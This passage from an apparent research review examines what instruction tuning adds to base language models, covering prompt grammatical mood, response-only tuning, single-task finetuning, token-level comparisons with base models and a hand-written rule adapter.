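### Commands and statements before and after tuning

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) collected the data for this calculation in *The language of prompting*. They tested the base model OPT and its instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML, each at 1.3 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the base model LLaMA 30B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive (SST-2 and IMDB), decided whether one text follows from another (RTE and CB), and answered yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and easy science questions (ARC-Easy). The researchers wrote three sets of ten prompts that differed only in grammatical mood. One prompt for film reviews was "Tell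 me if you find this movie review positive", and its counterparts were "Do you find this movie review positive?" and "You find this movie review positive." They ran each prompt on 500 examples per dataset.

Models generally did better with questions and commands than with statements, and neither questions nor commands were consistently ahead. In most cases, tuning did not widen the gap between statements and the other moods dramatically. Subtracting OPT's accuracy from OPT-IML's gives the gain from tuning in percentage points:

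| Dataset | 1.3B, statements | 1.3B, commands | 30B, statements | 30B, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −1 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| IMDB | 20 | 19 | 1 | 21 |
| RTE | 11 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| CB | 10 | 9 | 33 | 21 |
| BoolQ | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 7 | 39 | 39 |

Averaged over the twelve comparisons, tuning raised accuracy by 15.0 points with commands and 13.5 with statements, so about nine-tenths of the gain remained without the command. For the 30B models alone, the averages are 19.3 and 19.4. These averages are calculated from the published accuracies, and the individual results vary a lot. In two of the twelve cases, nearly all of the gain depended on the command. Both involved film-review datasets that OPT-IML had been tuned on, so tuning may have tied those tasks to the wording of its training prompts. But the same two datasets show no such effect at the other model size,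 and for the 30B models on CB and BoolQ, tuning raised accuracy more with statements than with commands.

The study also provides some evidence about the word "you", although the researchers did not set out to test it. They compared active prompts with passive ones, and in their example the passive version, "Is this movie review found positive?", no longer addresses anyone. Scores on the two versions differed by less than three points for both OPT-IML models on every dataset.

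A serious limitation is that every prompt ended with the answer options and the word "Answer:", and the researchers compared only the probabilities of those options. The test therefore couldn't detect the failure that tuning is supposed to fix, in which the base model continues a command with another command. The ending also made the task fairly clear regardless of the sentence before it. OPT-IML 30B got 72% of BoolQ right with no instruction and 65% with commands, though on RTE removing the instruction cut its accuracy from 70% to 41%. The study therefore shows that mood had little effect on how much tuning improved the choice between answers, but not whether mood affects a model's tendency to answer at all.

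The effect of tuning can depend heavily on whether the prompt contains a question. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares OLMo 2 base models with their tuned versions on tracking where things are in a story. Tuning raised scores by up to 52.4 points on an explicit version of the task, which required answers to open-ended questions. It didn't help on an implicit version, where the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. These results could mean that tuning teaches a model to recognise a request, but they fit equally well with tuning teaching the form of an answer, which is closer to the paper's own interpretation. They also don't test the effect of grammatical mood, because a fair statement prompt would still have to express a wish.

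### Sentence types in tuned models

More recent studies use stronger models but leave out the base models. *RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025) tested ten tuned models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on four sets of mathematics and science problems. It changed only the instructions before each problem. "Solve the problem step by step" became "The problem should be solved step by step", "Could you solve the problem step by step" or "How important it is to solve the problem step by step!"

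The largest shift in accuracy was 16.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the shift amounts to five of them. The researchers had let the program choose partly at random among likely tokens, which can change a score by a few problems even when the prompt stays the same. When the program always picked the most probable token, the same model's shift on AIME fell to 6.7 points, or two problems.

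Models whose replies changed less with the sentence type also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.73 when decoding was not random. Problem difficulty could explain this correlation, because the calculation pools easy and hard problem sets, and easy problems could produce replies that are both consistent and correct. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that better models are less sensitive to sentence type.

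In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) argues that grammatical mood matters a great deal, at least across languages. He split the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into 56 blocks, had a model translate them into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and measured how well four tuned models followed 22 of the blocks. He then rewrote one block, about what not to do while saving code changes, as a list of facts such as "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools". The variance of the scores across languages fell by 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had never followed the Mandarin original, followed the new version every time.

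In another experiment, removing instructions from the Spanish prompt slightly improved, on average, how well Haiku followed the remaining ones, as if the instructions had been interfering with each other. After Mason rewrote three blocks of commands as declarations, removing instructions made it worse. He concludes that models have learned how much force an imperative carries in each language, and that declarations avoid the problem.

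The evidence for this is thin. For some behaviours, the model under test also judged its own output. Mason gives the number as 7 of the 22 tests in the text but 18 in a table caption. He acknowledges that self-judging could introduce bias, that he ran each test only three times, and that the Spanish experiments used a single model. The p-value for the 81% reduction is 0.045, the lowest possible when comparing one rewritten block with 21 others (1/22).

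The rewriting also doesn't isolate grammatical mood, because it replaced a paragraph with a list that gives the status of each item, and that change could help on its own. Elsewhere in the analysis, Mason counts "Do X" as declarative and contrasts it with conditional instructions such as "When X, do Y not Z". Still, the result does show that a tuned model can act on a plain description of how things stand, which would be surprising if tuning had taught it to respond only to imperatives.

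### Training on inputs without commands

Changing the training inputs tests the account from the other side. Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on single narrow tasks, using the same chat markers as in ordinary instruction tuning. The table gives the models' win rates on general requests against a copy tuned on the LIMA pairs, with standard deviations over five training runs:

| Training data | Input | Output | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
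|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 2.4% ± 0.1 | 4.7% ± 0.6 |
| MBPP (374 examples) | "Write a function to ..." | Python code | 16.9% ± 0.7 | 10.4% ± 1.0 |
| GSM (1,000) | Math word problem | Worked solution | 23.7% ± 0.7 | 30.3% ± 0.6 |
| Poetry (571) | "Write a poem called X" | Poem | 22.9% ± 1.0 | 21.9% ± 0.5 |
| Recipes (1,000) | "Recipe for X" | Ingredients and steps | 14.6% ± 0.8 | 21.5% ± 0.9 |
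| Chess (1,000) | Two players' ratings | Moves of a game | 2.1% ± 0.4 | 6.3% ± 1.1 |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for Poetry on Llama-2-7B, but in the results table that is the GSM figure.)

Models trained on any of the datasets except Chess responded to general requests. If the tuned copy's score is taken as 50%, training on GSM closed about 45% of the gap to the tuned copy for Llama-2-7B and 57% for OLMo. Training on Recipes closed 26% and 37%, respectively.

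The inputs in MBPP and Poetry are commands, while the recipe inputs are titles ("Recipe for X") and a typical GSM problem describes a situation and ends with a question, such as how many clips Natalia sold altogether. If tuning worked by showing a model commands followed by their fulfilment, as the command-language account holds, MBPP and Poetry should have a clear advantage, but they don't. On Llama-2-7B, the two datasets with commands average 19.9% and the two without average 19.2%. On OLMo, the datasets with commands average 16.2% and those without average 25.9%.

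Hewitt and colleagues don't make this comparison and didn't design their experiment for it. The datasets differ in their responses and sizes as well as their inputs. A GSM solution explains something in English, so it is closer than a Python function to a good answer to most general requests. This alone could explain GSM's lead over MBPP. The recipes have a different problem. Their steps are imperatives, so a model trained on them has practised writing commands, though not obeying them.

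The win rate also measures more than obedience to commands. Some test requests are plain questions, such as "How did US states get their names?", and a GSM model might do well on these because it was trained to answer questions. Separate win rates for imperatives and questions would help show how well the model obeys commands.

Chat markers are another possible explanation for the models' responses, besides grammar, but they are not enough by themselves. The Chess models had the same markers and input-output pairs, and they wrote chess games in response to almost everything. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games have predictable openings.

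The cleanest way to remove these confounds would be to change only the inputs. A researcher could train one model on the recipes with the input "Write a recipe for X", train another on the same recipes with "Recipe for X", and test both on imperatives about other subjects. If the second model followed them as well as the first, differences in response content could not explain the result. Response tuning goes further by removing the inputs.

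Despite its confounds, the table counts against the strong version of the account. Models learned to carry out general requests from data with few or no commands in the inputs. Either they had already learned to interpret commands during pretraining, as Jozdien suggested of GPT-3, or they don't need that ability. The table doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which commands in the training data help somewhat.

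### Narrow training and general behaviour

Hewitt and colleagues took a model trained only on GSM math problems and measured how closely each test request resembled those problems and how closely the model's response resembled GSM solutions. When a request was very similar to a GSM problem, the model used the dataset's style and notation. For most other requests, the only trace of the training was at the end of the reply, where the model added four hash signs and a number, as GSM solutions do. Similarly, the recipe model began its reply about the names of US states with a hyphen, like the first line of an ingredient list, and then gave a fairly coherent answer.

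A base model that a company trains for one task may still act as a general assistant when it receives other requests. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend that developers put such a model through the same tests and safety trials as a general-purpose chatbot before they deploy it.

### Whether models read the wording at all

The grammar of an instruction can matter only if the model uses the instruction. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, examined whether an earlier kind of tuned model does. They took more than 800 language tasks, each with a written definition and examples, trained T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on some of them, and tested it on the others. In one version, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to the list of permitted answers and deleted the definitions of other tasks.

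Models trained and tested with stripped definitions scored almost as well as those given the originals. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on examples with the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training items per task, these models scored almost the same as models trained on correct examples, and with 200 they scored only slightly worse.

To find out where the improvement came from, Kung and Peng calculated the score that picking permitted answers at random would get on the classification tasks, which was 42.6%. The untuned model scored about 13%, mostly because only 27% of its outputs were permitted answers. After training on a single item per task, 97% of its outputs were permitted answers and its score rose to 43%. Almost all of this gain could therefore have come from learning the answer format. With 200 items per task, the score reached 52%, so the larger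 dataset taught the model something beyond the format.

The experiment with definitions has a weakness, however, because the models given stripped definitions still received examples of the task in both training and testing. They could work out the task from those examples, so the result shows that the definitions were largely redundant, not that the models would ignore a definition if it were their only clue.

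A later test suggests that a more general instruction-tuned model also responds to some of the wording. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 varied instructions, scored 44.4 on tasks that required free text, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference answer. When the researchers removed the definitions and left one example, its score fell to 34.8. On classification tasks, where the list of permitted answers remained, it lost only about three points. Kung and Peng note that pretrained models, which they did not study, may already have some understanding of instructions.

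A more demanding test gives a model an instruction that conflicts with what it usually does. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used five tuned Qwen3.5 models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the same question twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a conflicting one. The conflicting instructions asked for a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a math problem. They measured how often a model ignored the change:

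failure rate = (questions with the usual correct answer both times) / (questions answered correctly under the usual instruction)

The rate covers only questions that the model can answer, so a failure cannot come from ignorance of the subject. On RACE-Middle, a reading test for schoolchildren, the failure rate was 96% for the smallest model, 98% for the 2B model and 4% for the largest. On three sentiment datasets, it was 94% to 98% for the smallest model and below 9% for the largest. Larger models did not always fail less often. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the 27B model gave the undoubled answer 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the 9B model.

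Wording mattered most for the mid-sized models. For the 9B model on sentences from financial news, the failure rate averaged 57% over three versions of the conflicting instruction, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the model must have obeyed some versions far more reliably than others. One of the three versions for math was a statement, "The required output is a transformed answer," and the other two were commands. Separate results for each version would have provided a small test of whether grammatical mood matters, but Farajidizaji and Raina report only averages and their spread.

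The five models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. If that recipe had taught them to follow commands in general, even the smallest should have followed the conflicting instructions. They may instead have learned to recognise a familiar kind of question and answer it as usual. Or the small models may have processed the instruction but been unable to carry it out, since they had to find the right answer and then change it without writing out any reasoning. That explanation is less convincing for multiple choice, where a random letter would have satisfied the conflicting instruction three times out of four.

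None of this shows what tuning contributed, because the study did not test base models. The same scoring would work on the base versions for multiple choice and sentiment, since it needs only the probabilities of the permitted answers. If a 27B base model chose wrong options when asked to, it would have learned to take account of such instructions before tuning. If it kept choosing the right ones, the tuned model's behavior would have come from training after pretraining, which for these models may include more than instruction tuning.

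## Testing whether tuning teaches the link between request and response

In single-task finetuning, each output still responds to its input, so a model could learn from the pairs how a response depends on a request. Response tuning prevents this by removing the requests from the training data.

### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues replaced every request in LIMA's 1,030 request-response pairs with an empty string. They kept the chat markers, so each training example was an empty user turn followed by a full reply. The rest of the training was the same.

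Instruction tuning trains p(y | x), the probability of a response y given a request x. Response tuning trains only p(y), the probability of a response regardless of the request. Its training data show what good responses look like as a group, but not which response goes with which request.

At test time, the researchers put real requests in the user's turn. The model always wrote its most probable next token, so it could produce a good answer only if every token of that answer was the most probable at its position. In a blog post about the work with his colleagues, Hewitt recalls that he expected the model to produce nonsense. He had tried the method as an extreme case of degraded instructions, to confirm that it didn't work.

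It worked well. The table gives win rates against a twin, a copy of the same base model trained on the full pairs, with standard deviations over five training runs:

| Model | Base | Response-tuned | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% ± 0.1 | 43.3% ± 1.1 | 86% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 4.7% ± 0.6 | 43.7% ± 1.7 | 86% |

The twin counts as 50%, so the share for Llama is (43.3 − 2.4) / (50 − 2.4), or about 86%. Under the command-language account, training without requests should have produced little or no gain, so this result is the strongest evidence against that account so far.

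An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran much the same experiment at about the same time. They used four newer base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2) and the responses from three datasets, including LIMA. They also deleted the marker for the user's turn, so it first appeared in the test. GPT-4 rated the replies to 800 requests on five qualities, such as helpfulness and depth. With LIMA and Llama 3.1 8B, the average rating was 2.12 for the base model, 3.70 after response tuning and 3.88 after training on the pairs, so response tuning recovered 90% of the gain from training on the pairs. Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the shares calculated from the published ratings range from 72% to 94%.

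Their win rates were somewhat lower than Hewitt and colleagues'. The larger Gemma model won 40% of comparisons with its twins and the smaller one 38%, averaged over the datasets. OLMo-7B won 37%. An and colleagues trained every model for ten passes with a memory-saving method, whereas Hewitt and colleagues chose the number of passes separately for each method, which may explain part of the difference. (A caption in Hewitt and colleagues' appendix also gives 36% for OLMo, but their results table and main text say about 43%.)

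### The ranking test

If response tuning can't teach a model which answer goes with which request, the model must have learned this earlier. Hewitt and colleagues looked for the link in base models by drawing two request-response pairs at random and checking whether

p(response | request) > p(other response | request)

Here "other response" is the answer to the other request. Guessing would give 50%.

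On pairs from Alpaca, a set of instructions that none of these models were tuned on, the base version of Llama-2-7B preferred the right response in 80.4% of cases and the version tuned on LIMA did so in 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models were at least as good as the tuned ones at matching responses to requests.

The test has two weaknesses, which bias its results in opposite directions. One is that a random response is usually about a different subject. A model can reject it just because a text about volcanoes rarely follows a line about tiramisu, even if the model hasn't learned to treat that line as a request. A harder test would compare the recipe with a short history of tiramisu or, when the request was for five items, a list of five with a list of three.

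The other weakness is that raw probabilities depend heavily on length and vocabulary. Suppose the right response has 200 tokens with an average penalty of 1, and the wrong one has 50 tokens with an average penalty of 2. The wrong response then has the smaller total penalty, 100 against 200, even though its tokens fit worse on average. Unusual words also lower a text's probability. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replacing the objects in a story with made-up words made the story between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁷ times less likely.

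Such differences add noise, so the base models may recognise the right response more often than 75% to 80% of the time. Comparing the probability of the same response after two different requests would fix this, because length and vocabulary would be identical in both cases.

### From ranking to answering

A base model can rank answers well and still not answer, because it may give something that isn't an answer at all a higher probability than any of them. Under the style account's formula, tuning changes this by lifting all replies by the same factor. In the example below, with invented numbers for a request for a recipe, the factor is 500, and the last column rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%:

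| Continuation | Base model | Weight after tuning | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another request | 0.90 | 0.90 | 15.0% |
| The right answer | 0.008 | 4 | 66.8% |
| An answer to something else | 0.002 | 1 | 16.7% |
| Other text | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.5% |

The right answer rises from less than 1% to about 67%, but it is still four times as likely as the wrong one.

Bayes' rule shows why training on p(y) could have this effect. For a fixed request x,

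p(y | x) ∝ p(y) · p(x | y)

where p(x | y) is how likely it is that this request came before response y. Suppose training replaces p(y) with a new distribution q(y), in which assistant-like replies are common, and leaves p(x | y) alone. The new probability of a response is then

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y)

The ratio q(y) / p(y) is the score s(y) in the style account's formula, and in the example it is 500 for both answers. Response tuning provides q(y) and pretraining provides p(x | y), so learning p(response) can yield p(response | request).

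The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a real model will behave this way. A model trained only with empty user turns could have learned to answer only empty turns, or to write a typical LIMA reply to everything, much as the chess models wrote chess games. The ranking test supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. Hewitt and colleagues report results for base and instruction-tuned models, but not for response-tuned ones. A more direct check would measure how much response tuning raises the probability of right and wrong answers to the same request. If reweighting is the whole explanation, both should rise by about the same factor.

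The factors may differ, and response tuning could then go wrong. If the wrong answer belongs to a kind that is especially common in the training data, its factor might be 2,500 instead of 500. Its weight would then be 5 against the right answer's 4, and the model would be more likely to produce it. Training on pairs can correct such cases because it shows the model which response fits the request.

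According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), Ren and colleagues (2024) intervened on models' knowledge and found that tuning aligns instructions with what a model already knows rather than adding new knowledge.

### Clues in the markers and the responses

After the requests are deleted, the chat markers still contain the words "user" and "assistant", which may help the model a little. Hewitt and colleagues replaced those words with "A" and "B" and repeated the whole experiment on Llama-2-7B, including the choice of training length. The win rate was 41.8%, compared with 43.3% for the original markers.

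Responses can also repeat the request. One LIMA response begins by introducing some common concerns about planting trees to offset carbon emissions, which nearly restates the question. A model trained on many such openings could learn to restate a request and then answer its own restatement. GPT-4 found 99 such responses among the 1,030 and rewrote them without the restatement. With the edited data, response-tuned OLMo won 43.3% of comparisons with an OLMo model trained on the same edited responses and their requests, almost the same as the 43.7% with the original data.

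The five runs behind that average had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, three times as large as before, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 37% and 50%. Given the control, restatement is unlikely to explain most of the effect, but it could explain a modest part.

It also leaves subtler clues in place. A tree-planting reply without its first sentence is still obviously about tree planting. Many assistant replies also address a "you", as in An and colleagues' example "I'd love to help you plan your 3-day Paris itinerary!" This implies that someone asked for an itinerary and that the speaker is glad to provide one. A model trained on such replies never sees the request, but it can still learn that it is speaking to someone who wants help. Response tuning therefore can't separate the style account from the account based on the speaker's purpose.

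An and colleagues came closer to removing these clues by training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages from news articles. The two samples they print, about companies' social media policies and a sculpture in Edinburgh, don't answer a question or address anyone. The model still explained how bees make honey and how to cook a French omelette. Its average rating was 3.24, which is 64% of the way from the base model to the version trained on LIMA's pairs. Training on the LIMA responses alone had closed 90% of this gap, so training on answers does help. However, GPT-4o had edited the passages into a "friendly and conversational assistant style", so the experiment removed the requests and most signs of a listener but kept the assistant's manner.

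The researchers also tried response-only examples in a prompt, without any training. They removed the requests from URIAL, a fixed prompt with sample exchanges, and two base models scored about as well as with the full version. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the shortened prompt still states the link between request and response in words. It opens by explaining that users write their queries under one heading and that the assistant's responses go under another. It also tells the model to be helpful.

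### What the requests add

Models trained on full pairs still win more often than response-tuned ones, either because their answers fit the requests better or because the judge prefers their style.

Style could also inflate the response-tuned models' scores. Much of their lead over the base models may come from writing in complete, orderly paragraphs and then stopping. But each comparison is against a twin that writes in much the same style, and a well-written reply to the wrong question should lose to one that answers the request. One could check this by shuffling the twin's replies among the requests and measuring how often the mismatched replies win. If the judging depends on relevance, that rate should be close to zero.

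According to An and colleagues' human ratings, the response-tuned models usually answered the question. Three students rated replies to 805 requests, under guidelines that classed irrelevant replies as unacceptable. They accepted 1% to 6% of the base models' replies, 82% to 98% of the response-tuned models' and 86% to 99% of the twins'.

In some of the comparisons that the response-tuned models lost, the answers differed in layout. When asked for common topics in computer science interviews, the response-tuned Llama listed them in a sentence, while the instruction-tuned Llama wrote a numbered list, which the automatic judge preferred. Some of the instruction-tuned models' lead may therefore reflect formatting.

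Training on the requests also helps the model get details right. InFoBench breaks each of 500 instructions into separate requirements and counts how many a reply meets. With Alpaca's data, Llama 3.1 8B met 36% before tuning, 69% after response tuning and 77% after training on pairs. Response tuning therefore achieved 80% of the gain from training on pairs, and this share was between 80% and 90% for all four base models. One instruction asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. The reweighting example would lead us to expect this kind of error, since the correct and incorrect versions are both good replies on the right subject, and the base model probably has only a slight preference between them.

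Requests seem to matter less for problems with a single correct answer. On the GSM8K math problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44% after response tuning on Alpaca and 51% after training on the request-response pairs. With the Dolly dataset, however, response tuning scored slightly higher, at 47% to 45%. The untuned model scored 56%. Every prompt included eight worked examples, which help a base model in particular.

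### Refusals without the requests they refuse

Refusing harmful requests is a stricter test of the link between request and response, because the model must refuse some requests and answer others. An and colleagues added up to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses. Each refusal gave a reason, such as a rule against harming animals, but the response-tuned models were trained without the requests that prompted the refusals.

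Gemma 2 9B, trained on Alpaca responses, refused 42% of harmful requests without the added refusals and 88% with 500 of them. The version trained on request-response pairs refused 92%. Refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose less, from 17% to 32%, so the model had not simply become more likely to refuse everything. The version trained on pairs refused 28% of these harmless requests.

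Other models did much worse. Mistral 7B refused 49% with the same data, while its twin refused 89%. Gemma 2 2B, trained on LIMA responses and 500 refusals, refused 25%, about as often as it did without the 500 refusals, while its twin refused 69%. An and colleagues point out that the gap is smaller for the larger Gemma model, and suggest that larger models with more pretraining have a better grasp of instructions. Even the successes don't require much understanding, because a refusal that mentions cruelty to animals makes clear what kind of request it answers. But the failures show that a recovered share of 80% or 90% for ordinary requests doesn't carry over to every decision a tuned model has to make.

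### Training on the requests as well

Shi and colleagues went in the opposite direction and trained on the tokens of both request and response:

loss = −log p(request) − log p(response | request)

If models needed more practice with requests, the new loss should help. For Llama-2-7B trained on LIMA, the win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 barely changed, from 33.1% with the standard loss to 32.9% with the new one. On a dataset with long requests and very short answers, however, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8%.

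The losses on the responses fit reduced overfitting, the researchers' explanation, better than they fit a missing link between request and response. With LIMA, the new method raised the average loss on the training responses from 1.37 to 1.45 and lowered it on new responses from 1.32 to 1.17. But the lower loss on new responses didn't improve the win rate.

Shi and colleagues also tried to prevent overfitting by penalising the model for departing from the base model's predictions. On LIMA, the penalty cut the win rate in a harder version of AlpacaEval from 2.58% to 0.06%, close to the base model's 0.01%. In terms of the reweighting example, the penalty stopped tuning from boosting answers as much as they needed.

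The best way to treat the requests may also depend on what a study measures. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* reports that the standard loss often performs worse than the best alternative and leaves models less robust to changes in the prompt.

### Constraints that a program can check

Both response-tuning studies used base models from 2023 and 2024 and relied mainly on people or language models to judge how well a reply followed its request. It is not yet known whether the results hold for newer base models, many of which were trained partly on instruction data, or on tests that depend less on subjective judgment.

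IFEval is such a test. Its requests contain constraints that a program can check. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists 25 types of constraint, such as including certain keywords, writing a given number of paragraphs or replying only in a specified language. A reply that ignores the constraint fails, even if it is fluent and friendly.

Some recent evidence suggests that the general form of a model's replies affects even these scores. *InstructReplay* (2026) covers 60 checkpoints of models further trained on facts. Checkpoints whose replies stayed closer to the original model's length tended to score higher on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between relative length and score. Pass rates also fell by 55 to 77 points on constraints about format, content, and opening and closing phrases, so missed word counts are not the main reason for the lower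 scores. But the factual training may have damaged the models in several ways at once, causing both the short replies and the missed constraints.

Training on pairs doesn't make models robust to constraints either. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), simple constraints changed the form of tuned models' replies and also made them less informative. In blind ratings, people scored the constrained replies 16% to 44% lower on information and 7% to 29% lower on surface qualities. A constraint on hedging lowered quality by 26% in both models tested, although it didn't limit length, depth or structure. The researchers' explanation is that tuning partly teaches a narrow set of response templates. They also found an internal signature of the collapse in tuned models that was absent from base models. Tuning had therefore changed how the models processed the prompts, which simply reweighting p(y)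 toward those templates doesn't explain.

Response tuning should have the most difficulty with constraints that its training responses violate. Suppose a request asks for an answer in Italian, and the base model gives Italian answers ten times the weight of English ones. If training on English replies multiplies the weight of English answers by 500 and that of Italian answers by only 20, an English answer becomes more likely, by 500 to 200. A copy trained on request-response pairs could learn to make an exception, but only if its training requests include constraints of this kind. An IFEval comparison of base, response-tuned and instruction-tuned copies of the same model should therefore report each type of constraint separately. If the response-tuned copy matches the instruction-tuned one except on constraints that its training responses violate, then pretraining supplied most of the link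 between request and response, and paired data taught the exceptions.

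## Measuring how little has to change, and whether ability is added

The success of response tuning suggests that a base model can already match answers to requests but gives those answers too little probability. If so, once a tuned model's answer has begun, the base model should predict most of the tokens that follow, which researchers can check one by one. Even a high rate of agreement between the models would not show whether the remaining changes are simple or whether any of them adds an ability the base model lacked.

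### Comparing answers token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model answer a request, always choosing its most probable token. They then gave the base model the same request and the answer up to a given position, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They call the position "unshifted" if that token ranks first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

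Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of positions were unshifted between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and another 14.5% were marginal. Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which were tuned without preference training, gave similar results when compared with their base models. Lin and colleagues report that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in all three pairs, but the Llama-2 figures imply 7.8%.

The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise a reply or set its tone. Some open the reply ("Thank", "Hello", "Great") or start a list ("Here", "1"), while others introduce a warning or refusal ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). In an answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the animal's size were unshifted. Shifts were most common near the beginning of a reply. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. The base model could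 write a fluent answer by itself when given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

These figures describe a base model that receives the tuned model's text at every step. In a 200-token answer, it would choose a different token about 45 times. If it were writing alone, the first of those choices could lead to an entirely different answer. Some of the agreement also comes from words that almost any model can predict, such as the one after "on the other". Repeating the measurement with a mismatched request before each answer would show how much of the agreement depends on the request.

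The result also depends on the method of tuning. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, repeated the comparison on models they had tuned with full finetuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, and with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added ones. LoRA changed few of the base model's choices, however large the dataset, and its changes clustered in the first 5% of each sentence. Full finetuning changed many more, and spread them more evenly. Hewitt and colleagues used full finetuning in their response-tuning experiments, so their models may have moved further from the base models than Lin and colleagues' figures suggest.

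### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the missing openings and layout with a prompt called URIAL. It begins with a general description of the exchange, then gives as few as three example requests with answers. The new request comes last, in the same layout, so the natural continuation is another answer.

URIAL's example answers are written differently from those in an ordinary prompt with examples. An ordinary example answer to a question about types of renewable energy might be "Solar energy, wind energy" and so on. The URIAL version affirms the question, gives some background, goes through the items in detail and ends with a friendly summary. In another URIAL example, the question is how a detective could get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights, so the answer can demonstrate both role-play and caution.

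Lin and colleagues tested the URIAL prompt on 1,000 requests from nine datasets and had the answers scored for six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and engagement. With URIAL, the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the tuned versions their developers had released.

URIAL changes no parameters, so the base models must already have had whatever ability these answers show. But the prompt supplies more than style, because it also makes explicit how a response relates to a request. The comparison between plain and rewritten examples comes closer to isolating style. The base model already answered requests when given plain examples, but Lin and colleagues observed that people often disliked those answers, even when they contained no factual errors. The change of style made people like the model's answers more.

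### Few changes and simple changes

A change that affects few tokens can still be complex. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a weak chess engine that picks the same move as a strong one 95% of the time. Working out which moves to change, and how, could still require most of the strong engine's skill.

They therefore tried to write the change down by hand. Their adapter is a small set of rules that adjusts the base model's predictions at every step, without any training:

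p_a(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) scales the results to add up to 1. Each rule gives every token a score, and p_rules is proportional to e raised to the sum of a token's scores. A score of +4 multiplies a token's probability relative to a token with a score of 0 by about 55, and a score of −4 divides it by the same amount. Tokens with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities as in the base model.

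There are three rules:

1. The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily as the response gets longer.
2. Fifteen tokens have their scores changed by fixed amounts at every step. For example, the rule strongly discourages the left angle bracket, which appears in the chat markers, and words such as "I" and "We", which base models used when they wrongly refused to respond.
3. Every token that the response already contains receives a penalty.

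The table shows win rates against Llama-2-7B tuned on LIMA, with recovered shares calculated as before:

| Model | Win rate | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 2.4% ± 0.1 | 0% |
| With all three rules | 24.4% ± 0.4 | 46% |
| Without the ending rule | 10.4% ± 0.3 | 17% |
| Without the repetition rule | 14.3% ± 0.6 | 25% |
| Without the 15 token changes | 16.3% ± 0.3 | 29% |

The adapter did about as well as the best single-task finetuning on the same base model. None of its rules uses the content of the request, so the scores are the same whatever the user asks about. The adapter is therefore a working example of the style account's formula.

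The ablations seem to weaken that account, because a good part of the gap that researchers attribute to instruction following may come from faults that have little to do with instructions. With only the rules for ending and repetition, the base model recovers 29% of the gap, and adding the 15 token changes brings this to 46%. Almost any readable text, not just an assistant's response, has to stop in time and avoid repeating itself, and a base model that always picks its most probable token is prone to fail at both. Some of the token changes also fix problems with the chat template, such as the model copying its brackets.

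Hewitt and colleagues chose the rules and their weights by trial and error on a separate set of requests. They print three of the resulting answers, not selected for quality, and call all three coherent but only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. A simple change can therefore make a base model answer, but the rules close only half of the gap.

### Fewer plausible continuations

Ranking comparisons record only which token comes first. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many continuations a model treats as plausible. Their branching factor is

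B = exp(H / N)

where N is the length of the response in tokens and H is its entropy, a measure of the total uncertainty in the model's choices. A model that chose among four equally likely tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. If one token were almost certain every time, the factor would be close to 1.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. The branching factor of base models was usually two to five times that of their tuned versions. At the beginning of a response the difference could be tenfold, and in one case the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2. But the tuned models received their chat templates, so the prompt format may explain some of the difference.

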